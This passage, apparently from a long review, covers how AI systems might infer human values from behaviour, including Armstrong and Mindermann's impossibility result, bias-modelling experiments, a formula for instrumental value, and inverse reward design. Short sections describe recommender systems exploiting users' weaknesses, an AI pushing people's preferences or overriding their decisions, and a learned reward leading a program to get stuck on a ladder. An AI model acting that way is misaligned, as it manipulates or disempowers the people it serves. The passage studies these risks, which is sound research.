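Scientists face similar problems all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that this rule fails here, because some absurd pairs are extremely simple. The table applies their three examples to Ben, the shopper who took the anchovies.

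| Decision model | Reward function | What the pair implies about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Produces his actual behaviour whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and acts by pure habit |
| Picks the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake |
| Picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He always wants to do something else and always fails |

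To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. The argument has two steps. First, any pair that fits contains the policy, since applying *p* to *R* produces it. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Second, a programmer who already has the policy can build each absurd pair by adding a few instructions. Together these give:

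*K*(absurd pair) ≤ *K*(π) + a small constant ≤ *K*(any pair that fits) + a slightly larger constant

The absurd pairs are therefore always among the simplest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change this, at least if the decision model can read the program that computes the reward function. Another suggestion is to require the decision model and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses the first pair in half of all situations and the second in the other half.

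The reversed reward is an even more troubling case. For any decision model *p*, define −*p* as the model that does with a reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π

If a person's behavior fits a sensible description of their reward and how they pursue it, it also fits a description in which they want the exact opposite and pursue it exactly backwards. The second description is longer by only about two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes them. A machine that adopted the reversed reward would do the worst possible thing by the person's real standards.

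Opposite rewards can also fit a single act when the person isn't so perverse. In an example from the same work, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. She could fold, but she calls, which settles the bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the unlikely hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

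### How far the theorems reach

The results about simplicity depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same pair differ by at most a constant, but that constant has no upper limit across all possible languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results only for "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, take little code. Most ordinary languages seem to qualify, though what counts as little is a matter of judgement.

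Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Any sensible account of a person must include many details about their biases, such as why an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about a famous puzzle in decision theory after hearing an argument. Finally, thinkers have searched for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for human rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann call their conclusion a conjecture.

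This is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the alternatives. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that produces it might contain something like real wants and a real decision process. Even then, the absurd pairs would be only slightly longer, and the reversed reward would remain, since that result doesn't depend on the conjecture.

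Physicists could split the history of the universe into absurd laws and absurd starting conditions in the same way, so one might also object that the argument proves too much. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, we can use either. We cannot do this with reward functions, because a machine acts on them, and two that predict the same behaviour may lead it to do opposite things.

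The problem is not confined to exotic decision models. Many developers train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of answers, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that such choices cannot separate how good the answers are from how much attention people pay or which answer they pick by default. In its model:

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = attention × (*v*A − *v*B) + default

*q* is how often people choose A, and *v* is the value they would give each answer after careful thought. If *q* is 73%, the left side is about 1. With attention set at 1, this fits a value gap of 1 and no default. It also fits a gap of −1 and a default of 2, which would mean that people would think B is better but usually pick A, for example because it comes first. Researchers can't tell these two explanations apart by using a larger sample or a larger model unless they add some further restriction.

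### Modelling the errors

One reply is to find out how people err and correct for it. Researchers have built decision models for several specific biases, including short-sightedness and an excessive preference for immediate rewards. When such a model is right, a bias can even help an observer infer what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated walker near a hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational walker backs away whichever reward is larger, so its choice doesn't reveal its preference. An optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, and an observer who knows about the optimism can then tell which reward it wants.

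Cruder corrections also help. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), estimating *b* from the data worked better on simulated biased comparisons than assuming it was 1.

A wrong model, however, can be worse than none. Suppose an observer decides that the student in Shah and colleagues' example overvalues immediate rewards. Her long nights at the keyboard then look like something she enjoys for its own sake, and a machine trying to help her might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

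Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the bias instead of assuming one. They simulated twelve kinds of walker in small mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted. Half also made random errors. The researchers used a neural network as the decision model. They scored each program by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the reward function the program had inferred. They also checked how well each program predicted the walkers' moves after the walls changed.

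| How the program treated the walker's errors | Share of available reward, average over all walkers | Moves predicted correctly, rational walker |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed there were none | 67% | 61% |
| Assumed random noise | 80% | 60% |
| Learned them from mazes where it knew the rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Started from a rational model, then adjusted it | 86% | 64% |
| Learned them with no starting assumption | 3% | 72% |

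The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. The program with no starting assumption predicted moves best, but its reward functions were almost useless, so predictive accuracy alone cannot validate a model of someone's values. One of the two successful programs was given known rewards, and the other started from the assumption that walkers are nearly rational.

The neural network was also imprecise. For a perfectly rational walker, it recovered about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact model of rational planning. But the exact model recovered only 9% when the walker made random errors. The experiment is from 2019, and better networks would probably narrow the gap between 87% and 98%, but they would still need outside help.

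A machine can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users with confirmation bias, who interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe. An assistant that only watches such a user can settle on a false picture of their preferences and keep making serious mistakes indefinitely. The paper proves that the assistant can recover the preferences if it sets the rewards to zero for a period. But the proof assumes that the bias depends on the user's beliefs in a particular way, and the method fails for some biases that stay fixed.

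### Decision models from psychology

Psychologists' findings about how people simplify decisions may narrow the range of plausible decision models. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, people had described the shortcuts they used. Some considered whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and others counted how many features favoured each patient.

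The model has two stages. It first transforms each feature with a rule that it learns for that person, and then adds up the results and compares the patients:

P(patient 1 over patient 2) = σ(Σ *h*ᵢ(patient 1) − Σ *h*ᵢ(patient 2))

Each *h*ᵢ is the rule for one feature, such as a step that jumps from zero to one at the first dependent. The function σ turns the difference into a probability. If σ has the usual S-shape, the model is the noisy choice rule with *b* = 1. A feature's rule can also depend on another feature. Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from a few axioms, including that the order of the patients should make no difference.

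They fitted a separate model to each of 55 people from two earlier studies, training it on 70% of the person's choices and testing it on the rest. They also created five artificial decision-makers with known rules. One gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, and then added random noise.

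| Model | 15 people, first study | 40 people, second study | Five artificial decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices no better than logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a fixed weight. The two-stage model's advantage is that it describes the rules. For the artificial decision-maker above, it found the jumps at the first dependent and at six years, which neither the regression nor the decision tree clearly showed. For one real participant, it suggested that extra years of life counted only when the patient had no dependents.

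This is useful evidence about how people decide, but it doesn't separate wants from errors. A participant who treats one dependent and four dependents alike may believe the two cases deserve equal weight, or may be saving effort, and the model fits either way. The axiom about order does separate wants from errors, since it rules out any preference for the patient who happens to come first. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what should count as a want. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people depart from the ideal process their axioms describe, and that a system built on the axioms may match an idealised person instead of the real one.

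### Borrowing people's judgments of one another

Normative assumptions specify what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must already share many of them, because we constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and we often agree. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so we cannot have reached these judgments from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone.

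Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of assumptions that help separate what people want from the errors they make. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Others concern how people would like to change, for instance by losing their unconscious prejudices. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

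A machine could instead learn these assumptions from people. The generative program in Baker and colleagues' food-truck experiment assumed that the walker was nearly rational, and its conclusions closely matched those of human onlookers. This suggests that people make much the same assumption, at least when they watch someone choose where to eat. But this agreement doesn't show that the judgements are correct. People are often unaware of their own biases, and where cultures explain behaviour differently, a machine would have to choose between their explanations.

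Language models may be a convenient source, since they learn from text full of such judgments. Armstrong makes this case in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, partly in answer to an objection from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell thought it would be ridiculous to suppose that the chess champion Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agrees, but adds that he has tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and failed, because she missed the chances he gave her. We know that Kasparov wanted to win because we know about prize money and world champions, which we couldn't learn from the moves.

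Armstrong then described the same weak move to GPT-3, an early language model, in two settings. In the first, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000, and GPT-3 generated the answer that he definitely wanted to win. In the second, he was encouraging his young daughter to play, and it generated the answer that he probably cared more about her enjoyment.

The demonstration is reasonable, but two familiar stories are a weak test, and nobody can check what an imaginary Kasparov wanted. One reader repeated the prompts and got sensible answers only from a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. The original version gave a wide range of unhelpful answers. Some of the assumptions may therefore come from the people who gave the feedback or the company that instructed them. Newer models would surely handle the examples better, but their answers would still reflect how people tend to interpret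 one another. Armstrong also warns that a machine may use a word like "flourishing" correctly in text and still apply it to the wrong things in the world.

The process that produces the behaviour could also be evidence of what someone wants. If Alice's poker strategy were a computer program, we could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when she was likely to win or likely to lose. That would settle whether she wanted the money. In a human brain, though, we would first have to work out which activity stands for "likely to win", which again requires interpretation.

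### Testing on agents with known preferences

With real people, researchers can't check an inferred reward function against the truth, but they can with artificial agents whose goals they know. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) tried this with three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The study gave each model written instructions to hold one of 23 sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment or equally about its own money and a partner's, and then tried to recover those priorities from the model's choices.

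Each model played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy it knew. In one, players contributed to a common fund. In another, they had to contribute enough between them to avoid the risk of a shared loss. In the third, they drew on a resource that could run out. There were 500 scenarios for each game, and the model played 100 of them ten times to show how consistent it was. Leaving out a constant that sets the scale, the reward function was:

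*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *eE*

*X* is the player's own money, *Y* is the partner's and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weights *m*, *q* and *e* measure how much the player cares about money, inequality and the environment, and *a* is the partner's share of the concern for money. The decision model had five more parameters, for inconsistency, discounting of later rewards, failure to plan ahead, a habit of repeating the last move, and purely random choices. The program estimated all of these together.

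The estimated priorities correlated with the instructed ones at 0.92 in the shared-loss game, 0.89 in the common-fund game and 0.87 in the resource game. A separate set of 15 choice tasks, ten established and five designed for the study, gave a slightly lower correlation of 0.83. These correlations are high partly because many of the instructed priorities were extreme. Intermediate priorities were harder to distinguish, with instructed weights of 0.33 and 0.5 on money producing average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games.

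The largest failure involved models told to care only about the environment. Their environmental weight should have been 1 if they followed that instruction. Abels and colleagues' average estimate was 0.99 in the shared-loss game and 0.88 in the common-fund game, but only 0.42 in the resource game. The method may have inferred the wrong weight from their choices, or the models may not have followed the instruction in that game.

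One result suggests that some of the departures from the instructed priorities were real. Abels and colleagues compared their full method with a version that fixed the priorities at the instructed values and estimated only the errors. The full method predicted new choices better in all three games. This evidence is only suggestive, because in Shah and colleagues' mazes the best predictor had the worst reward function.

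The method also includes normative assumptions. The weights on money and the environment cannot be negative, and neither can the consistency parameter, which rules out a player who hates money but pursues it by mistake. The program also starts from the expectation that players make few errors. The absolute values of the three main weights must sum to 1, a convention that removes the ambiguity between strong wants and consistent choices. These choices are sensible, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and errors jointly does not uniquely separate them.

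Without any instructions about priorities, all three models seemed to give a partner's money about as much weight as their own in the separate choice tasks, but they gave it almost no weight in the games. The gap remained in the final round, where a failure to plan ahead could not explain it.

### The danger of learning the errors first

Knowledge of people's errors is also useful for exploiting them. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that bear on what the user enjoys and five tricks, such as cliffhangers, that keep people watching regardless. The chance that the user watches to the end is:

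exp(−*d*² − *t*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *t* is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit is 10 − 100*d*², where zero means they would have been equally happy doing something else.

Across 150 simulated users, a video service with full information about each user, optimizing only for completed views, got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them about 2.4 points a day worse off. A service that always picked the video they would enjoy most got them to finish only 46%, but left them about 3 points better off. Initial harm was greatest when a service started with information only about users' weaknesses and least when it started with information only about their preferences, though in the second case the harm grew as the service learned their weaknesses.

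Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a machine should learn what people value before it learns how they go wrong. Their simulation gives this limited support because it assumes that tricks never benefit the user. It also shows that the order of learning protects users only temporarily when the machine has the wrong aim, since every service that aimed for views moved towards the same harmful result. Still, their conclusion is a direct warning about methods that model biases first and work out values afterwards. For part of its development, such a system would be able to manipulate people before it had learned what is good for them.

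A system that does aim to satisfy people's preferences could also have an incentive to change those preferences or override people's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the system gives a small probability to the idea that whatever a person can be pushed into pursuing is what they really want, it may get a higher expected reward by pushing them towards something easy to satisfy. Even with the right reward function, it could gain by taking decisions away from someone who makes mistakes. Their mathematics has no term for self-determination, so a person's wish to run their own life would protect them only if the system had learned that they value it.

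## Deriving an unstated value from known ones

Even if a machine could perfectly separate a person's wants from their errors, it would learn only about things the person has had a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx proposes predicting the rest by using the values the machine has already learned as evidence of others.

### Wanting one thing because of another

When Miriam gets a flu shot, we assume she wants something and believes the shot will help her get it. De Font-Reaulx points out that wants can be explained the same way. Miriam wants the vaccine because she wants to avoid flu and believes vaccination makes flu less likely. An observer who knows both facts can infer that she wants the vaccine before she says or does anything about it.

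The vaccine has instrumental value for Miriam, and a chain of such values has to end in something she values for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx quotes the philosopher David Hume, who imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. For him, avoiding pain has intrinsic value.

De Font-Reaulx argues that the variety of human values does not make them unpredictable, because people's beliefs about cause and effect connect one value to another. Many AI researchers assume that human values are too messy to predict from a few principles. People care about fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and the proof of Fermat's last theorem, which have no obvious common source. De Font-Reaulx accepts this variety, but he also cites neuroscience research that explains motivation as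 a calculation of expected value, in which the brain weighs the value of each possible result by its probability.

The argument also applies to events that have never happened. Nobody's behaviour shows how they feel about an unprecedented catastrophe, but if it would kill their family and destroy their home, we can safely infer that they don't want it. The argument is persuasive for anything that matters mainly because of its effects, so how far it solves the value generalization problem depends on how much of what people care about matters for that reason.

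### What a utility function leaves out

A utility function might give Miriam's vaccination a score of 5 and flu a score of −100, but it can't record that she wants the vaccination to avoid flu. If a new pill cured flu within an hour, a machine that had this reason would infer that the vaccination now matters less to her. With only the two scores, it would have no basis for changing either.

De Font-Reaulx also argues that inverse reinforcement learning does not distinguish means from ends. In reinforcement learning, the reward of a situation is what it is worth in itself, while its value also includes the worth of what it is likely to lead to. People choose according to value, so a program that treats their choices as direct evidence of reward may infer that Miriam enjoys being vaccinated, and it will have no way to infer that she dislikes flu.

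Treating means as ends leads to bad advice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes their taste but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion can be disastrous. In their example, a machine starts in a neutral state, passes through a means with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the start. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the machine has only a 1% chance of leaving the neutral state at each step. Repeating the loop then gives an average reward of about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward function mistakenly gives the means a score of 5, the machine will stay there forever,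 because staying appears to give 5 per step. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where players climb a ladder on the way to a key. A program with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The confusion is sometimes harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines why a common training method works well even though it describes people's choices poorly. One answer is that the program may learn how much worse each act is than the best one available. If it learns these differences exactly and treats them as the reward, the best course of action stays the same. But Marklund and colleagues note that programs did poorly in tests when they had learned the differences only approximately.

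### The formula and the flu vaccine

De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome *o* by adding its intrinsic value to the difference it makes to other outcomes:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

Here *r*(*o*) is the intrinsic value of *o*, and each *x*ᵢ is an outcome that *o* makes more or less likely. Impact(*o*, *x*) is the expected value of what happens with *x* if *o* occurs, minus the same quantity if *o* does not occur. It simplifies to:

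Impact(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*) − *V*(not *x*)] × [P(*x* | do(*o*)) − P(*x* | do(not *o*))]

The first bracket is how much the person cares whether *x* happens. The second is how much *o* changes the probability of *x* according to the person's world model, meaning their beliefs about what causes what.

To put invented numbers on Miriam's case, suppose that flu is worth −100 to her and its absence is worth 0. She believes that her risk of flu is 10% without the vaccine and 4% with it, and she dislikes the needle enough to give it an intrinsic value of −1. Then:

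Impact(vaccination, flu) = (−100 − 0) × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6

*V*(vaccination) = −1 + 6 = 5

The answer changes with her beliefs, even though her intrinsic values stay the same.

| What Miriam believes | Risk without vaccine | Risk with vaccine | Value of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine works and her risk is ordinary | 10% | 4% | 5 |
| The vaccine works and her risk is high | 30% | 12% | 17 |
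| The vaccine does nothing | 10% | 10% | −1 |
| She is already immune | 0% | 0% | −1 |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" operator in the formula. It represents bringing *o* about, which differs from merely learning that *o* is true. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients are at high risk of flu, and that a vaccine cuts their risk from 20% to 8% and everyone else's from 5% to 2%. The clinic vaccinates 90% of the high-risk patients but only 10% of the others, so 7.4% of vaccinated patients catch flu, compared with 6.5% of unvaccinated ones.

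If Miriam doesn't know which group she is in, learning that the clinic has vaccinated her is bad news, because it suggests that she is at high risk. A calculation based on those two rates would give the vaccine a value of −1.9 to her, even though the vaccine doesn't cause the high risk. If we instead treat the vaccination as an intervention, her chance of being in each group stays at 50%, so the vaccine lowers her risk by an average of 7.5 percentage points and is worth 6.5.

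With longer chains, the formula can count the same harm twice. Suppose flu is bad only because it always causes a fever, nothing else causes one, and a fever is worth −100. The formula makes flu worth −100, but it also makes the absence of flu worth +100, since that prevents a fever. The gap between them is 200, and the vaccine's impact doubles from 6 to 12. A simple correction is to add up only the intrinsic values of everything that *o* affects, so that the fever counts once.

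### From the vaccination back to the flu

An observer can also infer a value from a choice. If Miriam gets the shot, believes it lowers her risk of flu by six percentage points and rates the needle at −1, her choice makes sense only if she rates flu below about −17, because 0.06 × 17 is roughly 1. This gives only a minimum for how much she dislikes flu.

A single choice is also fairly weak evidence if people sometimes err. Under the noisy choice rule with *b* = 1, Miriam would get the shot 99% of the time if flu were worth −100 to her. If flu were worth only −10, the shot would be worth −0.4, but she would still get it 40% of the time. An observer who initially thought the two values equally likely would be about 71% confident in −100 after seeing her get the shot.

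Once the observer has estimated how bad flu is for Miriam, it can predict preferences she has never expressed. Suppose she sits next to someone coughing on a train and believes that staying there would raise her risk of flu from 4% to 9%. If flu is worth −100 to her, the added risk is worth −5, so she would probably accept a slightly worse seat elsewhere. But if she got the shot only because her employer required it, she may not mind flu much, and this prediction could be wrong.

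### What people want and what they would want if informed

If Miriam wrongly believes that the vaccine does nothing, it is worth −1 to her, though it would be worth 5 if she knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx raises the same problem with a man who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the smoker rates the pleasure of smoking at 5 and serious illness at −100. He thinks smoking raises his risk of illness by one percentage point, so smoking is worth 4 to him. If it actually raises his risk by 20 points, the same intrinsic values make it worth −15.

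De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help the man smoke. The answer also determines what counts as a correct prediction. A machine that predicts what he will ask for should use his own beliefs, and we can check its prediction by asking him. A machine that predicts what he would want if informed should use accurate beliefs. To check that prediction, we would have to tell him the facts and ask again, which would work only if he believed them.

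The case for using informed preferences is that the man cares about his health and is mistaken about a fact, and has not decided that smoking is worth the illness. But a machine that acted on informed preferences could override people whenever its information contradicted their beliefs, and its information might be wrong. New information can also change what people value for its own sake. If the man learned about lung disease by watching his brother die of it, he might come to dread illness far more, so his informed preference could depend on how he learned the facts. It therefore seems best for a machine to use informed preferences to decide what to tell people, and to be much more cautious about acting on them against someone's stated wishes.

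Calculating an informed preference requires separating a person's intrinsic values from their beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, tested a way to do this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the robot could not pass through walls. The other thought a robot leaving one side would reappear on the opposite side, and so was pleased to see it in any corner.

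Each simulated person chose between pairs of short paths. The standard method assumes that people add up the rewards along each path. Marklund and Van Roy's method also includes the person's own estimate of what will happen afterwards:

score of a path = rewards along the path + the person's estimate of future rewards from where it ends

The program estimated the rewards and the expectations separately, and recovered the same reward function from both people despite their different beliefs. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was faster when both paths ended on the same square, because the person's expectations about the future then cancelled out. Researchers might be able to do the same with real people by asking them, for example, to compare two journeys to the same hotel.

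This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want, because Marklund and Van Roy add a normative assumption. They assume that, apart from random errors, people prefer a path exactly when they prefer the future they imagine will follow it. This rules out, for instance, a person who consistently acts against their own goals.

### Where the formula runs short

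The formula must start from intrinsic values but offers no way to find them. De Font-Reaulx doubts that they are simply pleasure and pain, and his *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in people. Aronowitz goes further in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, arguing that neither intrinsic rewards nor expected instrumental value is a complete account of people's values. The emotional systems that Sarma and Hay describe could supply some widely shared starting points, such as fear of injury. They would help less with someone who values the survival of tigers for its own sake, because that value need not follow from anything else about the person.

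Some values also depend on others without being a means to them. A woman who values honesty may want to tell her friend the truth because doing so is honest, whether or not it has any good effects. Telling the truth is an example of honesty and does not cause it, so the Impact term does not capture this connection. A model could include such links, but it would need information about what she counts as honest. The formula also puts everything on a single scale, which may not fit some people's values.

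Even where the links are causal, an observer has to know what the person believes about them. The vaccine's impact of 6 could mean that Miriam rates flu at −100 and expects a six-percentage-point reduction in her risk, or that she rates it at −600 and expects a one-point reduction. Her decision about the vaccine would be the same in both cases, but the predicted impact of a five-point increase in risk on the train would be −5 in the first and −30 in the second. Asking Miriam what she believes about the vaccine would help, and is probably easier than asking her to put a number on flu.

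Errors also build up along a chain. An observer who is 90% sure of each of four independent links should be only about 66% sure that all four are right. If the observer overestimates the strength of each link by 25%, the final estimate will be nearly two and a half times too large. This matters most when drawbacks and benefits almost cancel out. The vaccine stops being worthwhile for Miriam if she thinks it lowers her risk by less than one point, whereas a scorpion in the bedroom is bad under almost any plausible estimate. The method is therefore most reliable for large and obvious harms. Preferences about these harms are important for safety, but they are also the ones strangers already find easiest to predict.

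Finally, people don't always want the means to their ends. A man may care about his health, know that exercise would improve it, and still have no wish to exercise. The formula would give exercise a high value for him. His behaviour also can't show whether that value describes a want he is failing to act on or a want he doesn't have.

### Evidence from social judgements

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, tested whether people combine desires, costs and relationships when they interpret what others do. In six experiments, 1,554 adults in the United States read short stories about pairs of people. In one story, two people at a food truck could bite from the same burrito, find a knife to divide it, or leave without eating. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how much the pair wanted the food, how close the two were,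 or how hard it would be to find a knife. They gave these ratings before and after learning what the pair did.

Like Baker and colleagues' generative program, Chen and colleagues' model works backwards from an action to the desires and circumstances behind it, which is what "inverse planning" means. It assumes that the pair tend to choose actions with higher utility:

*U* = *w*₁ × desire × satisfaction − *w*₂ × effort − *w*₃ × exposure × (1 − intimacy)^γ

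Satisfaction is how fully the action achieves the goal, and exposure is how vulnerable it makes the two people to each other, for instance through shared saliva. Intimacy, which runs from 0 to 1, reduces the discomfort of exposure at a rate set by γ. The weights *w*₁ to *w*₃ set how much each part matters. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed other actions the pair could have taken and scored every action. The food-truck experiment was more limited because the researchers had to list the options in advance.

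People's inferences followed the pattern the model predicted. If two people in a formal relationship bit from the same burrito, participants concluded that the pair must really want the burrito. Participants treated the same act as weaker evidence of a close relationship when the pair were very hungry or a knife was hard to find. Within each experiment, the correlation between the model's predictions and the average changes in people's ratings was between 0.98 and 0.99.

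Chen and colleagues then used a single utility function, with the same weights and γ, for all six experiments. Two of these involved situations other than food, such as sharing a bed or revealing a salary. The correlations were still between 0.96 and 0.99, although each experiment could have its own settings for how strongly observers reacted to evidence and how much their answers varied. Weights learned only from the food stories also predicted the average judgements in the other stories, with a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that one set of trade-offs can apply to quite different situations, as a generative model of preference requires.

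The model predicts individual answers less precisely than its fit to the averages suggests. Differences between the stories and conditions accounted for only 24% to 50% of the variation in individual answers. Chen and colleagues had not planned the test of a shared utility function in advance, and they adjusted the model after seeing its errors. In two of the experiments, the version they had planned predicted individual answers no better than a model that ignored relationships.

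The support for de Font-Reaulx is also indirect. Participants inferred desires and relationships from actions, and the characters were fictional, so nobody could check whether the inferences were right. In a direct test, researchers would ask real people about some of their values and beliefs, use the formula to predict their other values, and compare the predictions with what people reported about those values.

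### Learning what values mean and how much they matter

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to derive preferences from values. The program first learns what each value means in a particular setting, and then how much weight each agent gives that value.

They illustrate this with a choice between two driving routes. The route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability:

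city route = 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

highway = 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

This driver prefers the highway, although efficiency matters more to them and the city route is more efficient. Once the program has the weights, it can rank routes the driver has never taken.

The program learns what each value means from pairs of action sequences labelled with how much better one is than the other by that value. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights on these values that best explain an agent's behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated firefighters who balanced professionalism against saving people at any cost. The program recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002 and correctly predicted more than 99% of their preferences between random pairs of action sequences.

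A second test used simulated drivers on a map of part of Shanghai, with comfort as a third value. The program predicted between 95% and 99.8% of the drivers' preferences, but it sometimes got their weights wrong. Accurate predictions had not guaranteed the right values in Shah and colleagues' mazes either. For one driver who gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads in the simulation also tended to use less fuel, so different weights could lead to the same routes. The error would matter more if the driver had to choose between a fast road that used a lot of fuel and a slow one that used little.

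These tests were also easier than real life. The simulated agents really did choose by adding up weighted values, and the program had access to their full decision rules. An observer of real people would see only some of their choices. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps that assumption but sorts agents into groups, each with its own value system. If real people form such groups, a few choices might be enough to identify someone's group and predict many of their other preferences.

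Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call their structure of values "flat" because it is linear, meaning it only adds up weighted values. The structure also doesn't link means to ends, so their program could learn that a driver cares about efficiency, but not that she cares about it because she wants to get home before her children are asleep. It would still send her by the fastest road on an evening when the children were staying with their grandparents.

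## Correcting an incomplete instruction, and knowing when to ask

People often leave relevant facts out of their instructions. A driver whose children are away for the evening, for example, may not tell the car that she is in no hurry. A machine that receives an incomplete instruction can treat it as a clue to what the person meant, look for more clues in the surroundings, or ask.

### A written reward as evidence

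Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wrote a reward function for a robot crossing grass and dirt and never thought of lava. A robot would normally treat her reward function as the definition of its goal. In their method, inverse reward design, the robot instead treats it as evidence of what she wanted, and takes into account which situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

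People interpret one another's words in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. But we can't infer what Alice thought of lava from her silence about it, because she was designing for places without lava and had no reason to mention it.

The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they are designing for, called the training environment. Each route through that environment has features, such as the number of steps on grass, and a reward function gives each feature a weight. Let *p* be the weights Alice wrote (the proxy reward), *w* the weights she may have meant, and φ(*p*) the average features of the routes the robot takes in training when it follows *p*. Then:

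P(*p* | *w*) ∝ exp(*b* × *w* · φ(*p*))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The product *w* · φ(*p*) is how well the robot's training behaviour scores by the standard Alice had in mind, and *b* is how good she is at designing rewards. This is the noisy choice rule again, applied to a choice among reward functions. Bayesian inference then gives the posterior:

P(*w* | *p*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(*b* × *w* · φ(*p*)) / *Z*(*w*)

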